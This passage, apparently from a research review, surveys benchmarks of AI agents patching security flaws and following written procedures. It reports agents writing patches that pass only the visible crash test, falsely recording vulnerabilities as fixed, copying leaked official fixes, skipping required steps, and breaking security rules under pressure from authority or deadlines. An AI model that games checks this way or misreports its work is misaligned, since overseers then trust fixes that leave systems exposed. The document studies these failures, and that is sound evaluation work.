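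One of the flaws is in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler turns a program into simpler instructions, which its virtual machine then runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. One kind of assignment adds two values to the call, so packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments. The compiler calculated this limit correctly, but a later line of its code compared the count with 14 instead. With exactly 13 arguments, the compiler therefore did not pack them. The virtual machine counted 15, treated the arguments as packed, and read an ordinary value as the array's address in memory.

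The developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. The agent instead added a check that the value is an array, at the point in the virtual machine where the crash occurred. This stops the reported crash, which came from assigning to part of a string, but the equivalent operation on an array still crashes because it reads its arguments through a different routine. The check also passes if the first loose argument is an array. The virtual machine then treats that array as the full list of arguments, and the program continues with the wrong data instead of crashing, so the error may go unnoticed.

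### Harder tasks and more inputs

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. From a public collection of reproducible C and C++ flaws, they selected those whose real fix lay outside the crash stack. For each one, they searched the project's history for the newest version in which reversing the developers' fix brought the crash back. They then renamed variables, restructured loops and moved code around so that the old fix no longer matched the code.

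They also checked every fix by hand, because a commit labelled as a security fix may not be one. In the graphics library Skia, for example, a supposed fix only changed how the fuzzer's input was read, so the PoC no longer triggered the flaw. They discarded fixes that did not address the cause and removed unrelated changes from the rest, leaving 213 tasks from 32 projects.

On these tasks, at most 1.4% of any tested agent's patches were above the similarity threshold. The disguise is probably only part of the reason, because about 40% of the patches changed entirely different places from the correct fix and so scored zero for similarity.

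Shen and colleagues graded the patches by running two fuzzing stages of ten minutes each. The first stayed close to the path that led to the original crash and found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, while the second searched more widely and found 4. A patch had to stop all of these inputs from crashing the program. On inputs that crashed neither the vulnerable program nor the correctly patched one, the agent's version had to give the same output as the correctly patched program without causing a memory error. It also had to pass every unit test that the correctly patched program passed.

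Eleven agents took part, including three built for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government competition in automated repair. Most had a spending limit of $5 per task, and none had web access. The table shows results for five agents and averages for all eleven.

| Agent and model | Original PoC stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Valid behaviour kept | Solved (last two both met) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
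| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Codex stopped the original crash in about 207 of the 213 tasks, but only about 126 of those patches also passed the other tests. Of the 81 that failed, 33 left the program crashing on another input. The other 48 stopped every crash the fuzzers had found, but changed how the program handled valid input or broke a unit test. An organisation that tested only the original crash would have closed all 207 cases, about two in five of them wrongly.

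The PoC test also understates progress. Within OpenHands, the share of original crashes stopped rose only 2 percentage points when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5, but the share of tasks solved rose 16 points. Codex reached 61.5% with a $15 limit and didn't improve further at $25. Sixty-seven tasks went unsolved by all eleven agents.

The 59.2% is probably still slightly too high. The researchers reviewed Codex's accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% left part of the cause unfixed. Excluding those patches, about 9 of the 126, lowers the score to roughly 55%. But these tasks are harder than average by design, because the cause is never where the crash report points. An agency whose flaws are mostly where the crash reports point could expect better results.

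### How the patches went wrong

The most common mistake was adding a local guard, such as a length check or an early exit, near where the program crashed. It accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 false successes, and for similar shares for Claude Code and for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before the program would have written past its end, but the bad values that caused the problem then overflowed other lists. Only 33 of the 81 patches allowed another crash, so at least 8 of the 41 guards must have failed on valid input instead.

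Some patches stopped every crash but left or created wrong behaviour, because the agent hadn't found the faulty condition. Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, had a loop that skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but made the program return a model with a different number of faces.

Agents also removed the code that crashed. That can be the right fix, as when a program frees the same memory twice and the second free should be removed. But in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, the AIxCC system Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections, a feature its users rely on. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that it rejected valid input along with the attack.

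Shen and colleagues told every agent to fix the root cause and keep the program working correctly. But the command they provided for verifying the patch only replayed the PoC, so an agent could follow the verification step exactly and still get a clean result for a bad patch. The scores don't distinguish agents that stopped there from agents that looked for the cause and couldn't find it. A better verification step would help the first group more than the second.

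One such step is to attack the patch before accepting it. *P2Patch* (2026) attacks each accepted patch, and the next patch must also stop any confirmed bypass. Across 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacker got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs. Compared with patching once from the same report, the method raised two coverage scores on separate security tests from 0.78 to 0.85 and from 0.42 to 0.63. The gain is useful, but the extra attacks still missed a lot on the second measure.

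### What the developers wanted the code to do

PatchBench gets its valid inputs from fuzzers, which generate them without regard to the program's purpose. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, instead used the tests that developers wrote when they fixed each flaw. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C or C++, Go and Rust. After each patch, they built the program, ran the PoC ten times in case the crash was intermittent, ran the old tests, and then ran the developers' new tests, which were hidden from the agent.

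They illustrate the difference with PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. Calling `range(9.9, [])`, where the second endpoint is an empty list, crashed PHP. PHP gives each type of value a number, and `range()` added the numbers for its endpoints' types to check whether both endpoints were strings. A decimal number and a list add up to the same total as two strings, so PHP tried to read a value that wasn't a string as if it were one.

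An obvious patch is to check both endpoints just before the crash and raise an error unless both are strings. This stops the crash, passes PHP's old tests and looks careful, but it also rejects valid calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, for which PHP is supposed to convert the character 0 to a number and return a list. The developers' fix instead replaced the faulty addition with a direct type check, and their new test checks that `range(9.9, '0')` returns the exact list. A site that relied on the conversion would break after installing the first patch, and its owner might well undo the update.

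Le and colleagues ran three Claude models from successive generations in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on all 112 bugs.

| Model | PoC stopped | Old tests passed | Developers' new tests passed | PoC stopped but new tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

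The old tests barely helped to tell good patches from bad ones. Over the whole period, scores on the new tests rose by 17 percentage points and PoC scores by 12.5, although the paper says that scores on the new tests rose much more slowly. Its description fits better if progress is measured by the share of failures removed, since PoC failures fell by more than half and failures on the new tests by less than a third. A third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests.

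Two other experiments used Sonnet 4.0 and changed only the information given to the agent. With instructions for building and testing the program, the agent stopped the PoC in 23 of the 25 C and C++ cases, up from 18, but passed the developers' tests in only 9, up from 7. The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust, where most projects build the same way. When shown the PoC, which in Go is a short readable program, the agent stopped it in 59 of the 62 Go cases, up from 43, but passed the new tests in 30, up from 26. In C and C++, where the PoC is usually a file of raw data, seeing it changed neither score.

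So the extra help mostly made the agent better at passing the test it could see. Each condition was run only once, and differences of two or four cases could be chance, but the rise from 43 to 59 is unlikely to be.

### Leaks and faults in the harness

Some agents in these tests had access to the answer, and others lost marks for correct work. Le and colleagues found several cases of the first problem in runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. In one, the agent searched the web for a flaw in a Go compression package, opened the page with the official fix and copied its approach. In another, the description said the bug was a repeat of an earlier one, so the agent found the earlier fix in the project's version history and followed it almost line by line, which would be good practice for a developer in real work. In a third, the test harness had left the folder containing the official patch readable,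 and the agent's edits matched the patch exactly.

Other faults in the testing lowered scores. Before every shell command, Claude Code made a hidden call to a second model that the researchers' setup couldn't reach. Each call hung for about two minutes, so large projects ran out of time. On Fiber, a web framework, the agent fixed the flaw correctly, but the grading program recorded a failure because it couldn't insert the developers' tests into a file where the agent had added its own. Each fault affected between about 5% and 32% of cases in a full run, with test conflicts like this one at the upper end.

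None of the five agent benchmarks that Le and colleagues surveyed dealt with all the problems they had identified. SEC-bench leaves the full version history in place. If the copies that Codex and the other agents worked on included that history, some of the similarity that looked like memorisation may have come from the agents reading the fix there.

An unreliable PoC can also make a patch look better than it is. About a third of the kernel bugs that Shehada and colleagues collected don't crash on every attempt, so one run without a crash is weak evidence that a patch works. They ran each PoC in 26 virtual machines for ten minutes. Under this test, an earlier system's success rate fell to 1.4% from the published 5.4%, which had been measured with one machine per bug. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a similar problem that predates language models. An audit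 of older repair programs found that the PHP tests had used the patched copy of PHP to help check its own results.

### Flaws that don't crash

Most of this evidence is about memory errors in C and C++, for which a sanitizer gives a clear signal, but the tour site's missing ownership check doesn't cause a crash. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested patching on 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, where flaws often involve logins, permissions or unsafe web input.

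The best combination, SWE-Agent with Gemini 2.5, stopped the PoC for 61 of the 230 flaws, and 53 of those patches (23% of all flaws) also passed the unit tests, even though the agent was told which function was vulnerable. When agents had to find the function themselves, the best total was 43. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and by default they got one attempt without seeing results from the PoC, so the gap between this 23% and PatchBench's 59% is weak evidence of progress or of a difference between the languages.

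Feedback mattered more than anything else the researchers tried. When SWE-Agent was not told where the flaws were, up to five rounds of test results raised its repairs from 32 to 87. But the feedback came from the same tests that decided the score, so some of the extra patches may have passed the tests without fixing the flaw. The harness caused problems here too. Claude Code with DeepSeek-R1 repaired only six flaws, and 218 of its 224 failures were runs that hit the 30-minute limit.

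### Good patches that differ from the developers'

Failing a patch because it differs from the developers' choice may seem unfair. On the tour site, a request for another school's list could return "not allowed" or "not found". Both protect the pupils, but a test written for one response will fail the other. Program repair researchers have long allowed for such differences. In *DynaFix* (2025), two reviewers compared each test-passing patch with the developers' version and accepted a different repair if it had the same effect. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair*, recommend manual comparison for the same reason.

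The objection partly applies to the scores from developers' tests. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can be incomplete or too narrow, and treat the pass rate as a lower bound on real patch quality. Some of the 33 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC but failed the new tests may therefore be acceptable. The `range()` patch is not, because it removes intended PHP behaviour.

The objection applies less to PatchBench, which compares programs' outputs rather than how their code looks. Its strictest check requires outputs on valid input to match, and 18 of Codex's patches failed only that check. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 by hand and judged that none had properly fixed the flaw. They were reviewing their own benchmark, but even if half of those judgements were wrong, Codex's score would rise only from 59% to about 63%.

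A local guard can also be the right response for a few days. An agency under active attack might accept a patch that blocks the known exploit while someone looks for the cause. That patch is a mitigation and should be recorded as one. If the agent instead reports the flaw as fixed, the agency may close the case while the underlying flaw remains.

People also write defective security patches. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan et al., 2025) cites a study that found about 12% of security patches defective, as 7% did not fully remove the flaw and 5% introduced a new one. Comparing that 12% with Codex's 41% failure rate on PatchBench would be unfair to the agent, because the human patches covered all sorts of flaws and PatchBench selects difficult ones. None of these experiments gave human engineers the same tasks and limits as the agents.

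### Applying updates that already exist

The few tests of agents that install other people's patches are recent, and they mainly cover only one part of the work, upgrading the outside libraries a project uses.

*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 307 such upgrades in 43 real projects. Most of the researchers work for Snyk, which sells a scanner for vulnerable libraries and a repair agent called Evo. In the scanner's customer data, 94% of the reported flaws have a fixed version available, but customers have resolved only about 10%. An upgrade passed if the libraries installed, a new scan showed the targeted flaws gone, the project built, and every test that had worked before still worked. For comparison, a simple script installed the version that Snyk recommended and did nothing else.

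| Method | All 307 upgrades | The 163 where the script fails | Minor upgrades | Major upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 46.9% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Code alone | 59.6% | 36.2% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Code with Snyk's scan | 77.5% | 61.3% | 88% | 61% |
| Evo | 90.2% | 82.2% | 96% | 81% |

Without the scan for remaining flaws, all three agents score about 93%. Claude Code generally kept the project working, but often by skipping the necessary upgrade. Working alone, it failed 124 times, and in 107 of those cases the vulnerability was still there. In 70 of those 107, nearly a quarter of all 307 upgrades, it falsely recorded the vulnerability as fixed. Evo's 30 failures were easier to spot because 21 of them broke the build or the tests.

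Snyk's scanner graded the work, and both Evo and Claude Code with the scan knew which version the scanner recommended. Claude Code without the scan may have lost some marks for choosing versions that another vulnerability database considers safe. This can't explain Evo's lead over Claude Code with the scan, since both had the same information, but it would be good for someone other than the vendor to repeat the comparison.

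*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) used a more difficult set of 203 upgrades that had required a person to change the project's own code, and checked the agents' work with hidden tests. The best combination, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 100. The same model in Claude Code completed 70, so the harness again made a large difference. Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others, much like patching the tour site's download page but forgetting the edit page. *DepRepair* (2026) covers similar breakages but concentrates on a method that repairs the code in a single call to a model, so it provides less evidence about agents.

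Sometimes the official fix doesn't fit the version in use, as with PHP 8.1 and earlier in October 2026. Adapting a fix to an older version is called backporting. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), a specialised system called PortGPT produced patches that blocked the PoC and passed the developers' test in 36 of 45 cases, although it couldn't run anything while it worked. The general-purpose SWE-agent did worse than PortGPT but better than three other specialised tools.

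In all of these tests, the agent's work ends with files in a repository. No published controlled test appears to have an agent patch a running server, confirm that the old processes have stopped, and restore the previous version if something breaks. Testing the code alone can't replace this. Luo and colleagues mention that in September 2026 an automated library upgrade at Spotify passed all the existing safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users. Many projects don't even have such checks. Of the 475 candidate projects that installed and built for Pasiunaite and colleagues, only 199 had a test that would run.

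## Compliance with written procedures, measured step by step

Researchers check whether an agent took the required steps in the right order by recording each of its actions and comparing the record with the written procedure. Most of these tests come from customer service and office work. In them, agents often reach the right result without taking the required steps. Where researchers have sorted the failures by type, most were skipped steps.

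### From a written rule to a check

Suppose the tour site's procedure includes the rule "no deployment before the regression tests pass". Regression tests confirm that a change has not broken existing features. To check this rule automatically, a researcher decides which recorded actions count as deploying and which as running the tests. A short program can then find the deployment in the record and look for a test run before it.

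This check lets some breaches through. The table applies it, along with two stricter versions, to five possible records.

| What the agent did, in order | Tests ran before deployment | Those tests passed | No edits between the pass and the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, tests pass, deploy | Met | Met | Met |
| Edit, tests fail, deploy | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Edit, tests pass, edit again, deploy | Met | Met | Broken |
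| Edit, deploy, tests pass | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Edit, tests fail, stop | Met | Met | Met |

The rule's author probably meant the strictest version, although the rule doesn't mention later edits. The last record meets all three versions because the agent never deployed. If the task is to get the patch onto the server, the researcher also needs to check that the agent deployed it.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of check. Some apply only if the agent takes a certain action, while others require the agent to take the action and to do so at the right point in the sequence. The checks cover actions and their inputs but not the results returned, so each task fixes the relevant facts in advance. In one task, an employee wants a monitor that is in stock, and the manual requires the agent to take it from the warehouse, so any purchase order fails the check.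 For the tour site, a researcher could set up a case in which the tests are certain to fail and use a check that forbids any deployment.

Writing such checks by hand is slow, so Anand and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write them from the manuals. To catch misreadings, they also had it write a separate formal description of which actions the same passages allow, and when. They then used a solver, a program that searches for cases meeting a set of logical conditions, to look for sequences of up to 16 actions on which the checks and the description gave different results. A language model proposed repairs for up to five rounds, and the researchers read the remaining tasks. They kept 285 of the 703 generated tasks.

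Two machine-written readings of a manual can agree and still both be wrong. Anand and colleagues found no case where both readings contained the same invented rule, but they had to remove some bad checks by hand.

### The steps agents leave out

The 285 tasks cover six domains: office purchasing and travel, airline cabin safety, customer service for an airline, for a shop and for a phone company, and a doctor's duties in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. None of the domains involves security. Six small or mid-sized models attempted every task five times, and none came close to full compliance. An eight-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 passed every check in 29% to 58% of attempts, depending on the domain.

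Anand and colleagues sorted the 10,895 failed checks by cause. In 76%, the agent never took a required action. In 20% it took a forbidden action, and in only 2% it took the right actions in the wrong order. One omission can fail several checks, so these are not shares of failed runs. Still, an agent that breaks the tour site's testing rule seems more likely to skip the tests than to run them too late.

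Most of the skipped actions were lookups. In one task, a customer asks a shop to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6, the best model overall, looked up the customer, the order and both items, and found that the order could no longer be changed. It made no change and passed all five times. Two smaller models looked up the order and changed it straight away, and both failed all five times.

A security agent with the same habit might install a PHP update without checking which copies of PHP the site runs. Claude Code failed in a similar way when it skipped upgrades in Pasiunaite and colleagues' tests.

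### Right outcomes with missing steps

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores outcomes and steps separately on 120 customer-service tasks from banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one task, the agent has to file a dispute for a customer who received $60 from a cash machine but had $100 taken from their account. If the bank wants written confirmation of the complaint, US rules oblige it to tell the customer so and give an address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gives the customer this information.

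Seven models made 840 runs. The outcome was right in 69.3% of them, but only 13.8% of all runs had the right outcome and also passed every check on the steps. About four in five runs with the right outcome therefore broke at least one requirement.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and all steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
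| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, got the right outcome about as often as GPT-5.4 mini but followed the steps far less often. A test that measured only outcomes would have missed the newer model's improvement. None of the seven models was among the strongest available in October 2026.

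The 13.8% partly reflects strict scoring, since a run failed if it broke any requirement, however minor. A language model judged the requirements about wording, such as not promising the customer a particular result. Of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome but still failed, 329 failed only on requirements judged by the model. The model doesn't seem to have been too harsh, since its error rates imply that it passed 33 of the 120 runs an expert reviewed, while the expert passed 27. But Yu and colleagues had used those same runs to adjust the judge, and the expert's field was software engineering rather than financial regulation.

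The score also depends heavily on which rules it includes. GPT-5.4 scored 20.8% when the surrounding software submitted the customer's form, and 0.8% when the agent submitted it. Most of that gap came from checks that apply only when the agent submits the form. Without them, the second score rose to 18.3%.

Other tests of business procedures mostly grade the result. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on more than 1,800 tasks from ten kinds of procedure, including aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods. A simple tool-calling agent succeeded on 27% of tasks on average, and one that alternated between reasoning and tool calls succeeded on 48%. When agents had many more tools than a task needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time.

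Nandi et al. (2026) later published a version with procedures written by human experts. *One Step at a Time* (2026) uses it to test giving the agent one step at a time. The paper describes more than 2,000 tasks in 12 domains, with the best success rate in each domain ranging from 57% to 100%. Claude 4 Opus succeeded on 72.4% of tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63.3%. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so the two models differ in more than age, but a team can't assume that a newer model will follow its procedure better.

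These are rates of task success, so they don't measure how often an agent got the right answer by taking forbidden steps. Researchers disagree about whether SOP-Bench grades steps. Anand and colleagues say it checks the record of actions, while Yu and colleagues list it as not explicitly assessing the process.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench, which has 507 tasks from five business domains, grades the changes an agent leaves behind instead of its final message. In Microsoft's example, an AI travel agent reports that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the hotel booking is still empty. Grading this way would catch an agent that falsely claims to have installed a patch, but it could still miss a skipped step that leaves no lasting change, such as reading a log.

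### Rules under pressure

Instructions for urgent security work often come with a deadline and a senior official's name, as they did for the PHP updates. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such pressure affects compliance. Their benchmark, MAC-Bench, draws 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU AI Act and security standards such as the OWASP Top 10. Language models turned these rules into 4,128 scenarios with mock databases, servers and files, in which breaking a rule would help finish the task.

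Twelve models worked under pressure from authority and a deadline in AutoGen, a framework in which several agents divide a task. The table lists eight of the models.

| Model | Success | Compliance | Combined | Compliance, DevOps | Compliance, code security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% | 34.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% | 27.6% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 38.5% | 37.3% | 25% | 50% |
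| Claude 3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% | 43.1% | 35% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% | 18.6% | 15% | 25% |
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% | 47.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.6% | 25.1% | 22.7% | 15% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.1% | 22.4% | 19.5% | 10% | 35% |

Compliance here is an average in which serious rules count for more. An agent that follows three of four equally weighted rules scores 75% for that run. The share of runs with no breach can't be higher than the compliance score and is probably lower. The combined score is success multiplied by compliance.

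DevOps, the work of building, deploying and running software, is the domain closest to patching, and compliance there was only 10% to 35%. Agents skipped backup scripts, for example. Compliance was higher in code security, at 25% to 60%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that code security rules tend to have yes-or-no answers, while DevOps rules often concern a sequence of steps, such as running tests in order. These domain scores cover only five models, all old by October 2026, and look rounded to the nearest 5%.

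GPT-5 finished nearly every task but averaged only about a third on compliance, so high success can go with low compliance. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Their comparison of models doesn't support this well, because the least successful models also complied less than GPT-5. Their comparison of harnesses is better evidence. GPT-4o had 96.8% success and 38.5% compliance in AutoGen, compared with 88.5% and 72.1% as a single agent. They attribute this to each agent in a group attending to its own part of the task, with none keeping track of the whole policy. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

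The table's scores therefore probably understate compliance at an agency that uses one agent. But 72% compliance would still be poor for a procedure that protects a live server.

Zhao and colleagues also applied four kinds of pressure to six models, one kind at a time. The averages below come from the six models' scores.

| Pressure | What the request contains | Average compliance | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
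|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral request | 97% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Authority | An order from a senior executive | 48% | 62.1% | 40.2% |
| Urgency | A tight deadline with a lot at stake | 62% | 75.4% | 62.5% |
| Empathy | A personal or emotional appeal | 68% | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Obfuscation | Vague wording | 59% | 86.5% | 48.3% |

The models nearly always followed the rules without pressure, so a test with only neutral requests would have made them look safe. Appeals to authority reduced compliance the most. A claim that the chief executive had approved an exception led agents to skip audit logs or export data without encryption. GPT-5 complied less than the older GPT-4o under all four kinds of pressure. Zhao and colleagues say that vague wording is dangerous for smaller models because they can't work out a cautious interpretation, but that doesn't explain GPT-5's result of 48.3%.

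The scores show that agents broke rules but not why, so they don't establish that the behaviour was "Machiavellian", as the paper calls it. The paper also reports no comparison between its automatic grading and grading by human reviewers. The agents received a general charter of obligations, so they may not have seen the exact rule they broke. Their near-perfect scores when they were not under pressure suggest that this problem was minor.

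### The same task five times

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST, summarises tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. The same agent often got different results on the same task under the same conditions.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the submission, divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time, including taking the same actions in the same order. Robustness is how well it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures cause.

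Agents often coped well with technical faults such as a server that didn't respond, but a reworded request with the same meaning could make them fail or act differently. A patching agent might therefore handle two tickets for the same flaw differently just because they were worded differently. Most agents also couldn't tell which tasks they would get right, so an agent told to ask for help when unsure will fail to ask in many of the cases where it needs help.

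The models came out between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, which the Princeton University researchers attribute to these models having more ways to approach a task. The researchers also found that wrong answer keys and ambiguous tasks in existing benchmarks distorted their measurements, especially of how well an agent's confidence matches its results. The paper reports no separate figures for security work.

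MANTRA's repeated runs show how two models with similar averages can differ. In one domain, Qwen3 8B passed 54% of single attempts and Gemma 4 passed 58%. Qwen3 passed all five attempts on 23% of tasks and failed all five on 28%, so its results varied on the other 49%. Gemma 4's results varied on only 16% of tasks, and it failed all five attempts on 35%. Repeated runs would therefore expose more of Qwen3's errors than of Gemma 4's, which look more like consistent failures on the same tasks.

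Princeton's researchers expect unattended work on critical infrastructure to need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they say no current agent comes close. Five runs are too few to establish such a rate, because an agent that fails one run in twenty still has a 77% chance of passing all five. With the 20 trials per task that Microsoft used, its chance of passing them all falls to 36%. To be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is at least 99.9%, an agency would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

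### When the rule is unclear or wrong

Some failures happen because the procedure is poorly written. Nandi and colleagues reprint part of a real clinic's procedure that tells staff to verify a patient's insurance three to seven days before the appointment and again before check-in. It doesn't explain how to verify the insurance or why staff should do it twice. An experienced clerk probably knows, but an agent could reasonably treat the second instruction as a duplicate.

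A check can also be stricter than the rule. The video game's manual says that a diabetic patient needs insulin or a food high in glucose, such as cookies. The generated check accepted only cookies, although another page lists cake and yogurt. Anand and colleagues had to correct the check. At least one doubtful check seems to have survived their review. In that task, someone asks for eye drops for a patient who turns out to be glowing faintly. The manual passage printed beside the task prescribes anti-radiation medication, but the check requires bed rest. Unless another passage explains this, an agent that followed the manual would fail the check.

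Some rules can't be turned into a check on actions. Under the cabin-safety manual, for example, crew shouldn't tell passengers about a bomb threat. Banning all announcements would be too broad, and banning one exact sentence would be useless because crew could reveal the threat in other words. A security team would have the same problem with a rule against revealing details of a flaw before the fix is public. It would need a person or a language model to judge what the agent wrote.

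Bad rules explain only part of the low scores, however. In MAC-Bench, average compliance fell from 97% to 48% when a senior executive appeared to give the order, though the rules were no less clear than before. For MANTRA, Anand and colleagues discarded tasks whose conflicts they couldn't resolve automatically, and they say these conflicts came mainly from ambiguous passages. The remaining tasks probably have clearer rules than a typical manual, and agents still failed many of them. Because those tasks were discarded, MANTRA provides little evidence about what agents do when a rule is unclear.

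The tour site's testing rule could easily cause trouble. The site may have no regression tests, like many of the projects Pasiunaite and colleagues considered. One test may have been failing for months for an unrelated reason. Or attackers may already be exploiting the flaw, so waiting for the tests does more harm than deploying without them. A good engineer would ask whoever is responsible for the procedure to approve an exception and record the answer.

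These benchmarks don't reward that behaviour much. An agent that refused every override would probably do well on MAC-Bench, even though some executives do have the authority to waive a rule. In MANTRA's customer-service domains, the forbidden action that agents took most often was handing the case to a person when the policy expected them to deal with it themselves. An agency that picked its agent by either score might get one that never accepts a legitimate exception, or one that is too slow to ask for help.

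### From customer service to servers

Agents skip required steps, often in ways the result doesn't show, and this is the finding most likely to apply to security work. It holds for shops, banks and DevOps, and is consistent with the records from library upgrades that falsely list vulnerabilities as fixed. The failure rates are less likely to apply. Many of the requirements in CXBench concern what the agent told the customer, and writing a patch involves little communication of that kind. MAC-Bench is closest to security in subject, but its lowest scores come from groups of older models under heavy pressure.

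Security work is also harder to check. In MANTRA, each kind of action has its own named tool, so a program can easily find it in the record. A security agent usually has a shell, from which it could deploy a patch by copying files, restarting a service or running a script. A check that searches for a command called "deploy" would miss all three. The researcher has to look for changes on the server itself, or set up the harness so that only one command can deploy the patch.

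Models are trained heavily on software work, which might make them more likely to run tests without being told. It could also lead them to follow their usual habits where the written procedure differs. The benchmarks above don't establish which effect is stronger.

The evidence applies least to security playbooks, which are written procedures for handling incidents such as a suspected break-in. MANTRA and CXBench contain none, and MAC-Bench reports no separate score for incident response. On the tour site, a playbook might require the agent to copy the server's memory and logs before restarting it, because a restart can permanently destroy traces of the intruder. Mistakes in the order of steps were rare in MANTRA, but its tasks averaged only about three to six checks each, with the facts fixed at the start. During an incident, the agent might discover halfway through that a second server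 is affected, which changes the steps it should take.

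## Fixed workflows, general-purpose agents and capability scores

One remedy for skipped steps is a fixed workflow, in which code sets the order of the steps and calls a language model only for some of them. On the tour site, such a program would run the scanners, call a model to triage each result and write a patch, replay the exploit, run the tests, and block deployment if anything failed. The model couldn't skip the tests because the program would run them. A general-purpose agent such as Codex or Claude Code would instead get the written procedure, a shell and a goal, and choose its own steps.

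The best general-purpose agents now write more correct patches than well-known specialised patching systems. Fixed workflows are still better at getting a model to do the work that a procedure requires. These findings are compatible because the studies mostly measure different things.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge systems worked

The largest test of purpose-built systems was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed the seven finalists' code and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, which won the challenge.

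In the August 2025 final, the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source C and Java projects. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most written by hand so that models couldn't have seen the fixes in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and build resources, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report.

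A patch earned between 3 and 6 points, and an input that proved a flaw earned 1 or 2. Judging whether a scanner's report was real earned at most 1. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its total. A system could also earn up to 7 points by linking the proof, the patch and the scanner's report for the same flaw, or lose up to 7 by linking them wrongly. These linking points were the closest the competition came to scoring a record of the work, as the rest of the scoring rewarded results.

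All seven systems followed roughly the same sequence of steps to patch a bug. A model read the crash report and searched the code, and in four systems it wrote a separate analysis of the root cause before attempting a fix. Software then built the patched program, replayed the crash and, in six of the seven, ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model got the error and tried again. If everything passed, the system removed duplicates and submitted the patch.

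The three leading systems differed in how much they left to the model:

- Atlantis, from Team Atlanta, ran eight patching agents of different designs and took the first patch that passed. Some of the eight followed fixed workflows and others chose their own steps. A model also judged whether the patch addressed the root cause, and the system replayed more crashing inputs before submitting.
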